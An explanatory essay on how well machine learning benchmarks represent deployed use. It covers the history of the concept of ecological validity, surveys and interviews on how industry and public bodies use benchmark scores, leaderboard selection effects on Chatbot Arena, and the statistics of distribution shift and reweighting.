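# Ecological validity of machine learning benchmarks: how well research datasets represent deployed systems

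## What benchmarks measure and what ecological validity means

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed dataset or set of tasks, with a metric, that a research community shares to compare models. Researchers built benchmarks to find out which methods work better, but companies and public bodies also use them to choose which model to deploy. How useful a benchmark is for that choice depends largely on its ecological validity, the degree to which the test conditions represent those in which people will use the system.

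Benchmarks took their present form in the late 1980s as a way to hold researchers to account. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had funded artificial intelligence projects that promised far more than they delivered. In response, its programme manager Charles Wayne introduced shared speech datasets and used them to grade the work he funded. One of these, TIMIT, contains recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan note in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, that most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments and only 26 were Black. TIMIT let researchers compare speech recognisers under equal conditions, but it poorly represented the people who would later use them.

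### One classifier and its test

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test data, a metric, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1998, is a simple example. The learning problem is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grayscale image. The training data are 60,000 such images labeled with the correct answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts a classifier's internal numbers until it gets most of them right. The test data are 10,000 more images that the algorithm must not learn from. The metric is the percentage of test images that the classifier gets wrong. LeCun kept the leaderboard on his website for several years. In February 1999, its entries ranged from a simple linear classifier with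 12.0% errors (1,200 images) to a neural network system with 0.7% (70 images). Current methods miss about 13 images, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

The reasoning behind the test is statistical. Let $\ell$ equal 1 when the classifier $f$ names the wrong digit and 0 when it names the right one. The error on $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

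Researchers want to know the expected error $R(f)$, the average of $\ell$ over all the images that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions under which the measured error is a good estimate of the expected error. The test images must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. With 10,000 images and an error of 0.7%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.16 percentage points either way. When researchers tune one model after another against the same test images, the models may no longer be fully independent of those images, although weaker versions of the independence condition can suffice.

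The digits in MNIST come from an older collection by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which about two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high school students wrote the test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups, split the mixture into new training and test sets, and scaled and centred every image. This met the statistical condition that training and test data come from the same source. The score therefore estimates the error on digits from that mixture of writers, prepared in that way. The original split was in one respect a more realistic test, because a deployed digit reader regularly has to read digits from writers unlike those in its training data.

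The estimate has no such backing for any other source. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that data from a distribution P support predictions about data from a distribution Q only under strong assumptions about how P and Q are related. A difference between them is called a distribution shift, of which there are several formal kinds. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think it reasonable to deploy a digit recogniser trained on MNIST, because digits vary little from place to place and the ten categories never change. Their judgement is based on knowledge of handwriting, not on the MNIST score. It may also be too optimistic, because an earlier set of 9,298 digits from the US Postal Service includes a fair number that people cannot read, whereas people can read essentially every digit in MNIST.

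### Brunswik's term and its change of meaning

The term "ecological validity" comes from psychology, where it first had a much narrower meaning. In the 1940s, Egon Brunswik was studying how people and animals cope with an uncertain environment. People can't perceive another person's age directly, so they infer it from cues such as grey hair or a stoop. Brunswik called the correlation between a cue and the property behind it the cue's ecological validity. According to *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, he used a separate term, cue utilization, for the correlation between the cue and the observer's judgement. The two correlations can differ, as when an observer relies heavily on a cue that predicts little. Ecological validity in this sense is a property of a cue in an environment, and an experiment cannot have it.

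Brunswik had a different concept for experiments, representative design. *Representative Design* (1998), by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, states its rule that experimenters may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists followed this rule for the people in their experiments but ignored it for everything else, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond's example is research on how accurately people judge the character of others. Experimenters would recruit fifty or several hundred judges and show them all the same person. This gave them a sound basis for generalising about judges but almost none for generalising about the people being judged.

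Brunswik wanted experimenters to sample situations as they sampled people, from a population defined beforehand. Sampling whole situations also preserves the natural relationships among their features. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* applies this method to tests of symptom-checking apps. It gives age as an example. Older people have a higher risk of certain diseases, and an experimenter who varies age systematically, without regard to the disease, tends to remove that connection. MNIST's 10,000 test images avoid the error of relying on a single specimen, but they are still a sample of the handwriting of census employees and high school students.

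From the 1970s, psychologists increasingly used "ecological validity" to mean how realistic an experiment was, or how likely its results were to hold outside the laboratory. Ulric Neisser's 1976 attack on artificial laboratory tasks helped popularize this sense. Hammond objected strongly that the new usage merged the validity of cues with representative design, spoiling both concepts, and let authors claim that their experiments resembled the "real world" without saying which part of it they meant. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) takes up his complaint and traces the dispute back to the 1890s, when Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in puzzle boxes as unnatural. Thorndike replied that Mills had not named anything concretely wrong with them.

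Not every psychologist considers the later sense a corruption. John Kihlstrom, in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits it to Martin Orne and defends both uses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. The later sense has prevailed despite Hammond's objections, and there is little to gain from reopening the dispute. But his practical demand still applies. Anyone who calls a test realistic or unrealistic should name the conditions it is supposed to represent and show how it represents them.

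Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the broad sense of the term. Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, a section of a textbook on experimental methods, quoted Neisser alongside Steve Hanks's criticism of experiments in Tileworld, a toy environment whose agents had at most four possible actions and perfect, free information about their surroundings. Machine learning papers now tend to follow the definition in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020), by de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, which treats ecological validity as a special case of external validity that concerns whether findings generalise to naturally occurring scenarios. The codebook of *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, has reviewers of language-model benchmarks consider whether "a person really [would] use a model in this way". *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For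 Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Brunswik for ecological validity as the resemblance of benchmark tasks to real workflows, but that meaning is much closer to what he called representative design than to what he called ecological validity.

These definitions conflate whether a test resembles a deployment with whether its results carry over to that deployment. One can judge resemblance by inspecting the test and the deployment before anyone runs a model, but someone has to measure whether results carry over. A realistic test may predict deployment results badly, for instance because it is small, and an artificial test may predict them well. Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's conditions represent those of use, so one can judge it by inspection. It is a reason to expect results to carry over, though they may not.

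### How each kind of validity can fail alone

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It comes into question whenever that ability can't be measured directly, as with mathematical skill or medical knowledge. For machine learning, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes it as how well a dataset and its metric represent a task. *Agentic AI Scientists* reports a clear failure of construct validity. Asadi and colleagues found in 2026 that models they had fine-tuned reached top scores on benchmarks of questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. The wording of the questions probably gave the answers away. Even if every image in such a benchmark came from a hospital and every question were one a radiologist would ask, the score would still not measure the ability to read X-rays.

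Failures of this kind may be common. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that more than half had a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or no definition. Somewhat fewer than half came with no justification or evidence that they measured that ability. Such a benchmark may still be valid, but buyers have no argument or evidence to check.

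A benchmark can measure a genuine ability and still lack ecological validity if its test conditions do not occur in use. The VQA dataset contains more than 750,000 questions about photographs, and the task was motivated partly by a wish to help blind people. Sighted crowd workers wrote the questions and were told to stump a smart robot. A model that does well on VQA may be good at answering questions about pictures and may do equally well on other questions from crowd workers. But as de Vries and colleagues point out, the people who would benefit from the system never took part. Some benchmarks even test a task that has no users, such as GuessWhat, a game in which a player finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions.

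External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other data, places, times or tasks. It can fail even when a test fits its own deployment perfectly. Suppose the Census Bureau tests a digit reader on a random sample of its employees' forms and then uses it on the rest. The test measures digit reading under the conditions of use, but a school that buys the same reader because of that result may find that it misreads far more of the pupils' digits. Machine learning researchers usually use the term for this broader concern. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* starts from the observation that new methods often disappoint on datasets similar to the ones in the papers that introduced them.

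### Scores and rankings

A benchmark gives each model an absolute score and ranks competing models. The ranking can stay the same on new data even when the scores change. Suppose two digit readers have error rates of 0.7% and 1.6% on MNIST, but 5% and 9% on a bank's forms. A bank that chose the better reader and relied on its MNIST score would expect 70 errors in 10,000 digits and get 500, but it would still have chosen the better reader. Someone who has already decided to use a model and only has to pick one may therefore need much less from a benchmark than someone who has to decide whether any model is good enough.

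Model rankings appear to hold up better than accuracy scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt calls rankings the primary scientific export of benchmarks, because experiments in image classification found that the order of models stayed largely the same on new data while their accuracies changed. He does not extend this claim to benchmarks that average a language model's results over many tasks, where adding a weak model to the comparison can reorder the leaders. Even in image classification, rankings on an easy test can be a poor guide to harder ones. In the 1990s, support vector machines matched neural networks on digit recognition, which was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. Neural networks later proved clearly superior on ImageNet, a harder and far larger collection of photographs.

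Whether an absolute score is good enough depends on the use, and complaints that researchers neglect the use date back to the early years of shared datasets. In 1987 David Aha began distributing the collection that became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Jaime Carbonell (1992), writing in *Machine Learning*, the journal he edited, observed that researchers were using the Irvine datasets to report percentages of correct classifications "without regard to performance on a larger external task". He contrasted this with another branch of the field, whose researchers built the learning component into a larger problem-solving program and measured whether the whole program improved.

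In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) surveyed papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 148 that included experiments, 55 used data from the UCI repository and 34 used only UCI or synthetic data. Only one interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. She wrote that years of competition over the best iris and mushroom classifiers seemed to have had no effect on botany or mycology. She also explained that an accuracy figure alone cannot show whether a model is fit for use, since 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while a person about to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more.

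Wagstaff's count shows that authors seldom asked what their scores meant outside the benchmark, but not that the scores misled anyone, since a method that won on the Irvine data may well have won elsewhere too. She wanted researchers to report impact, in money saved, time conserved or lives preserved, which requires more than realistic test data. Someone choosing a model for a particular job often doesn't need evidence of impact, as long as the candidates' ranking or error rates would be about the same on that job as on the benchmark.

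## Why industry uses research benchmarks to choose models: publication records and interviews

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) write in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that industry practitioners increasingly use benchmarks to judge whether an algorithm is suitable for live deployment. They also write that once a research community adopts a benchmark, companies take it as a signal that models will perform in the real world as they do on the benchmark data. They offer no measurements for either claim. Their data cover which datasets researchers use in their publications, and so what a company would find if it consulted the research literature.

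Their data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked machine learning papers to tasks and datasets. They grouped some 26,700 papers into 133 tasks, such as image generation or sentiment analysis, and counted how often the papers on each task used each dataset. To express how unevenly researchers spread their work, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If papers on a task used dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and the average over the task's $n$ datasets is $\bar{x}$, then

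$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

Koch and colleagues multiplied the Gini coefficient by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. The result is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020, the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would reach that value if 55% of uses went to the most popular dataset, 25% to the next, 10% to the third and 5% to each of the other two. With the size and age of a task held constant, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, though by less in language processing.

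Researchers also often tested on datasets that others had built for a different task. In the median task, these borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8% of dataset use. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. Only 7.49% of image generation papers used a dataset made for that task. A dataset made for one purpose may represent another badly, though borrowing is not necessarily a fault. Twelve institutions, most of them elite and Western, had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses for which the origin was known.

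The catalogue depended on volunteers and automatic keyword searches, and it covered recent papers better than older ones. More importantly, it recorded publications rather than purchases. It shows that a company consulting published results would find most of them on a few popular datasets, many of them borrowed, but not how many companies consulted the results or what they did next.

### The appeal of a ready-made comparison

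Building a test set takes time and money, because someone has to collect realistic inputs, label them and choose a metric. With a public benchmark, a research institution has already paid for this work, and free software makes it easy for anyone to run a new model on the data. A shared metric also lets buyers compare products that their makers would otherwise describe differently.

Computer buyers relied on benchmarks before machine learning researchers did. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces benchmarks to tests of computer hardware, which helped customers choose among a growing number of machines. Standard tests were especially important to government agencies, which had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly. Private firms cared more about profit and could settle for cheaper, less rigorous comparisons.

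In *Datasets*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that practitioners can "outsource" the laborious work of model selection to a benchmark, in the hope that the kinds of model that do best on its leaderboard will also do best on their own data. They add that this is an oversimplification, because practitioners also care about computing costs, fairness, environmental impact and whether they can interpret a model's decisions.

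Their argument assumes that a company picks a type of model from the leaderboard and then trains it on its own data. Companies that use language models usually skip that training. In a study of deployed AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using software tools, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025, *Measuring Agents in Production*) found that 70% of teams used off-the-shelf models without further training. For such a team, the leaderboard ranks the very model it would deploy, which makes choosing by rank more tempting. But its users will meet that model inside a larger product, with the team's own instructions, documents and interface, none of which the benchmark tested.

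Researchers and buyers also want to know different things. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish learner-centric evaluations, which compare learning methods, from application-centric ones, which predict what will happen when a model is used in a particular setting. They were concerned that application developers were adopting the research community's evaluation methods, so they reviewed those methods in 200 papers from leading conferences on language, vision and medical imaging. All but five of the papers evaluated at least one model, but most gave single figures without error bars and few analysed the errors. Many of the common metrics also treat different errors alike. Accuracy, for example, is the same whether a fraud detector misses ten thefts or accuses ten honest customers. This may be acceptable to someone comparing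 learning methods, but a bank needs to know which kind of error a detector makes.

### What practitioners say they do

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks. Eight worked in product roles, eight were researchers and three worked on policy. The product group included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. The team found participants through professional networks, social media and referrals, then sorted 521 passages from the transcripts by topic.

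All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as proof that a model was good enough. Eighteen interview passages were about comparing two models in a standardised way, and three were about deciding from benchmark results whether to use a model for a particular purpose. These counts show how often a topic came up, not how often people made such decisions, but they fit what the participants said. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. A scientist who built safety tests for a company said he got nervous when colleagues argued that a benchmark result made a model ready for launch.

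Hardy and colleagues also concluded that a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. Their examples come from people who develop models. The scientist said falling scores sent his team back to look for mistakes before a release, and a research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Buyers probably also drop models with low scores, but these interviews provide little direct evidence of it, and the software developer's remark is evidence against it.

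For participants in product and policy roles, a high score was not enough to show that a model was suitable because, as Wagstaff had pointed out, whether a score is good enough depends on the use. An AI engineer said that scores of 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark were hard to judge without knowing how well people do on it. Many participants therefore built tests for their own uses, but others did not. The chief technology officer's company found no benchmark for the data its customers cared about and checked outputs by hand, because the differences that mattered were too subtle for an automated test.

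The sample was small and mostly male, and only a few participants had decided against using benchmarks. They may also have described their decisions as more careful than they were. The interviews predate several generations of models, but later studies have found much the same pattern.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who built products on language models, at organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies. They held the interviews between February and May 2025. About a third of the participants consulted public benchmarks or leaderboards when first looking for a model, and one used them to "narrow down my search". None reported running a full suite such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to evaluate a product in use. One called such suites "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Seventeen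 collected feedback from users, fifteen worked with experts in the field, and twelve began with informal trials that they called "vibe checks".

Several participants described these alternatives as unsystematic, so a team that distrusts public benchmarks does not necessarily have a better test of its own. van der Maden and colleagues also cite a study by Nahar and colleagues of teams at Microsoft, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their products and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc.

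Pan and colleagues conducted a larger study between April and November 2025. They surveyed 306 people who build agents, narrowed the responses to 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. These teams tried the most powerful models available to them and chose by how well each worked in their own application. Seventeen of the 20 used proprietary models. Three quarters of the teams relied on online experiments or expert feedback instead of formal benchmarks, partly because few suitable benchmarks existed and creating their own would have been hard. Human judgement was the main form of evaluation for 74% of the systems.

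These percentages probably do not hold for industry as a whole. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and many survey respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. Teams that forgo formal benchmarks may still use published scores. A team that tests only the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, and public scores are an obvious source, although Pan and colleagues do not report where the teams got their candidates.

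### Public buyers and the vendor's own figures

Public bodies have less freedom to rely on informal trials, because they must justify their choices. The City of Amsterdam studied its own practice before building a guide to language models for Dutch government work. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 city staff, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. The staff could not connect leaderboard numbers to their own uses, and even technical staff were unfamiliar with benchmarks such as MMLU. Yet they also said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top model and overlook others that might work equally well and fit the city's values better. Scores may therefore influence people more when they can't interpret them, since anyone can see which number is larger.

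Amsterdam responded with an overview of more than 30 models, with ratings from 1 to 5 for qualities such as factuality, alongside energy use, cost and bias. Much of the content still comes from benchmarks. To rate factuality, the city used 100 questions selected from each of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC, both machine-translated from English into Dutch. The ratings are easier to read than the original scores, but a civil servant can't use them to find out whether a model can simplify a letter about parking permits.

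Most public bodies buy finished AI products from vendors and may never see a model's scores. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined the form that a coalition of American state and local governments uses to question vendors, which has 23 open questions, including some on evaluation methods and performance. They analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. The answers often lacked the detail on evaluation that an agency would need. Agencies wanted the forms for due diligence, while vendors tended to see them as marketing or a minor obligation. Vendors also worried about legal risk and competitors. The coalition's own review mainly checked the forms for completeness, not accuracy.

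Even published benchmark scores come largely from model providers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* assembled results for some 80 language models, and about four in five scores came from the provider's own materials. Providers choose which benchmarks to report, and newer models often come with results on different benchmarks from older ones, so a buyer may find that two candidates have few scores in common. The venture capitalist in Hardy and colleagues' study said that public benchmarking had "become like propaganda".

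### How vendors' incentives affect a leaderboard

A leaderboard run by a third party should be harder for vendors to influence. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, became the best-known one for language models. It is not a benchmark in the strict sense, because it has no fixed dataset. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, so that a model with score $s_A$ should beat one with score $s_B$ with probability

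$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points to about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some providers had tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best result. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

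Publishing the best of several results raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good. Each version's measured score $\hat{\beta}_k$ is its true strength plus some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. With two or more versions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k],$$

so the published score tends to include some good luck. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is genuine, since the provider has found a better model.

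To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated larger numbers of versions, but their estimates are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

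Arena, which runs the leaderboard, published a point-by-point reply. It said that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It calculated that a provider would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and said that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed.

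Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena's reply on private testing is convincing about the size of the lasting effect, since new votes do gradually remove the effect of luck. But a buyer who reads only the ranking doesn't see the margins of error, and two copies of the same model were ranked four places apart. Arena also promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the provider had tested more than ten models at once. That would be a useful warning for anyone choosing a model soon after its launch.

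New votes can't correct for a model that its developer has tuned to please the people who vote. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. To test how much such data helps, they fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of training data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the gain may not carry over to the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard. The experiment shows that a developer could improve its ranking in this way, but not that any developer did.

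### How much weight scores carry in deployment decisions

These studies support a weaker claim than the one Koch and colleagues made. Some companies consult benchmarks when choosing models for live use, mostly to decide which ones to try. The final choice usually depends on their own trials, however informal, and no interview participant described launching a product because of a public score alone. It is unknown whether this practice is increasing, because none of the studies tracked the same organisations over time. The studies also rely mainly on people's own accounts of their decisions. A stronger test would follow several deployments from the first list of candidates to launch and record what changed people's minds.

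Public scores probably matter most to buyers who can't run their own trials. Many small public agencies may be in this position, but the evidence from Amsterdam is about what staff thought they would do with raw scores, and the American forms show only what vendors disclosed.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that banks use public benchmark results to draw up a shortlist of models, then run targeted tests where a candidate looks weak. But it also found that the ranking of models varied substantially between areas of business, so a bank that shortlists from a general leaderboard could leave out the best model for its purpose. The bank's own tests can expose a shortlisted model whose score was misleadingly high, but the omission of a better model is hard to notice because the bank never tests that model.

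## The conditions under which a benchmark result carries over to a deployment

A model's benchmark error is an average over the benchmark data, and its error in use is an average over the deployment data. Whether its score or rank carries over depends on how these averages compare.

Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that the benchmark's source produces the input $x$ with the correct answer $y$, and let $q(x,y)$ be the same probability in the deployment. With $\ell$ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, as before, the two expected errors of a model $f$ are

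$$R_P(f) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y), \qquad R_Q(f) = \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

Both sums use the same model and the same rule for counting errors, so their results can differ only if $p$ and $q$ differ. A bigger test set gives a more precise estimate of $R_P$ but does not reduce the difference between $R_P$ and $R_Q$.

### Kinds of distribution shift

One can write $p(x,y)$ as $p(y|x)\,p(x)$ or as $p(x|y)\,p(y)$, and the usual names for distribution shifts depend on which of these factors changes. Researchers long used the names inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found contradictory definitions of covariate shift and proposed standard ones.

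In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not, so $p(x) \neq q(x)$ and $p(y|x) = q(y|x)$. A bank that starts accepting faxed forms gives its digit reader more blurred digits, but the blurring does not change which answer is correct. In prior probability shift, the answers occur in different proportions but the inputs that go with each answer look the same, so $p(y) \neq q(y)$ and $p(x|y) = q(x|y)$. Prices contain more nines than postcodes do, but people write a nine the same way in both. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and answers changes, for example when $p(y|x) \neq q(y|x)$ although $p(x) = q(x)$. Many Germans write a 1 with a long upstroke that an American would read as a 7, so the same mark can have different correct answers in the two countries.

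Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for problems where the inputs determine the answer, and prior probability shift only for those where the answer causes the inputs. Medical diagnosis is usually the second kind of problem, since a disease causes its symptoms. When flu becomes more common, a coughing patient is more likely to have it, so $p(y|x)$ changes even though flu produces the same symptoms as before. Someone who assumed covariate shift would underestimate how many coughing patients have flu.

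Several factors can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought these mixed shifts were rarer than the pure kinds and, at the time, impossible to correct, but Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, considers most real shifts mixed. The main kind of shift probably depends on the type of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), image data shifts mainly in its inputs, because people label different images consistently. In tabular data, $p(y|x)$ often changes, because the tables leave out variables that matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, warn that existing distribution-shift benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, so what they show about which methods work may not hold when $p(y|x)$ changes.

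Companies can usually record the inputs their system receives much more easily than they can establish the correct answers. But they can't tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift has happened, because different joint distributions of inputs and answers can produce the same distribution of inputs (Tasche, 2023). If a clinic's scans look different from the benchmark's, the reason could be a new scanner or a larger share of sick patients. To find out which, the clinic needs some correct diagnoses or knowledge of its own circumstances.

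### Correcting a score by reweighting

Under covariate shift, one can estimate the deployment error from benchmark data without labelling anything new:

$$\begin{aligned} R_Q(f) &= \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,q(y|x)\,\ell(f(x),y) \\ &= \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y|x)\,\ell(f(x),y) \\ &= \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y|x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y). \end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the assumption that $p(y|x) = q(y|x)$, and the third multiplies and divides by $p(x)$. The result is an average over the benchmark's own distribution in which an error on input $x$ counts $q(x)/p(x)$ times. The estimate from $n$ test items is therefore

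$$\hat{R}_Q(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Suppose half the digits in a test set come from clean scans and half from faxes, and a model misreads 1% of the clean digits and 9% of the faxed ones. Its benchmark error is 5%. If 80% of a bank's forms arrive by fax, clean digits get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and faxed digits a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The estimated error at the bank is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 9% = 7.4%.

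Inputs rarely fall into two distinct groups, so researchers often estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell benchmark inputs from deployment inputs. If it trains on equal numbers of each, its probability $\pi(x)$ that an input came from the deployment approximates $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, so $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$ approximates the weight $q(x)/p(x)$. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use such a classifier to find out why a model does worse in a new setting.

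The formula fails when the deployment contains inputs that the benchmark lacks. A test set without faxes, for example, has no fax errors to weight. Inputs that are rare in the benchmark cause a milder problem. If faxes make up 0.1% of a test set of 10,000 digits and half of the bank's forms, half of the weight in the estimate falls on ten digits, each with a weight of 500. Training on weighted data has a similar drawback. Kanamori and Shimodaira, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), show that weighting removes the bias from covariate shift given unlimited data, but tends to make results more variable when data are limited.

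Cai and colleagues showed the limits of reweighting by training models on US census data to predict whether a person had a job. In one experiment, the training data over-represented people aged 25 or under, and the model was 69% accurate on the general population. Training a new model on reweighted data raised accuracy to 80%. In another experiment, the training data contained nobody over 25, so there were no older people to give more weight, and the model was 66% accurate. Adding people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. These experiments changed the training data, but reweighting also cannot fix a test set with nobody over 25.

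The formula also fails when the same input has different correct answers in the two places. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using data from West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. Weights based on those characteristics can't correct for that. When the researchers added education and trained a new model on West Virginia data, it was 70% accurate in Maryland.

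Given some correct answers from the deployment, one can measure how much each problem contributes. Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be a model's expected error on input $x$ in the benchmark and in the deployment. Cai and colleagues define a distribution $S$ concentrated on inputs that are common in both, and split the difference in error into three parts:

$$R_Q - R_P = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big).$$

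The part in the first brackets is large when the deployment has more of the hard inputs already in the benchmark, and reweighting may be enough. The middle part is the effect of a changed relationship between inputs and answers, which calls for new variables or new labels. The part in the last brackets comes from inputs that are rare or absent in the benchmark, and fixing it requires collecting more of them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two bracketed parts is somewhat arbitrary, but in the census experiments the method identified the problems they had built in.

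### A ranking that reverses

Reweighting also works for prior probability shift, with weights $q(y)/p(y)$, provided that $p(x|y)$ stays the same. Benchmark designers often cause this shift. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains that it arises when people select examples by their label, as when they build a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Balancing the test set helps in comparing methods, because a random sample might contain too few positives, but it can rank the wrong model first for the deployment.

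For a model that screens people for a disease, sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, and precision is the share of flagged people who are sick. If a fraction $\pi$ of the people screened are sick, the model's accuracy is $\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
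| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy on a benchmark with 50% sick | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy in use with 1% sick | 90.05% | 97.87% |
| Precision on the benchmark | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Precision in use | 8.8% | 30% |

In a deployment where 100 of 10,000 people are sick, model A flags 95 sick people and 990 healthy ones, while model B flags 85 sick people and 198 healthy ones. Model A is more accurate than model B only when more than about 44% of people are sick. Anyone who knows how common the disease is can work out before deployment which model will be more accurate, but only if the benchmark results include sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy.

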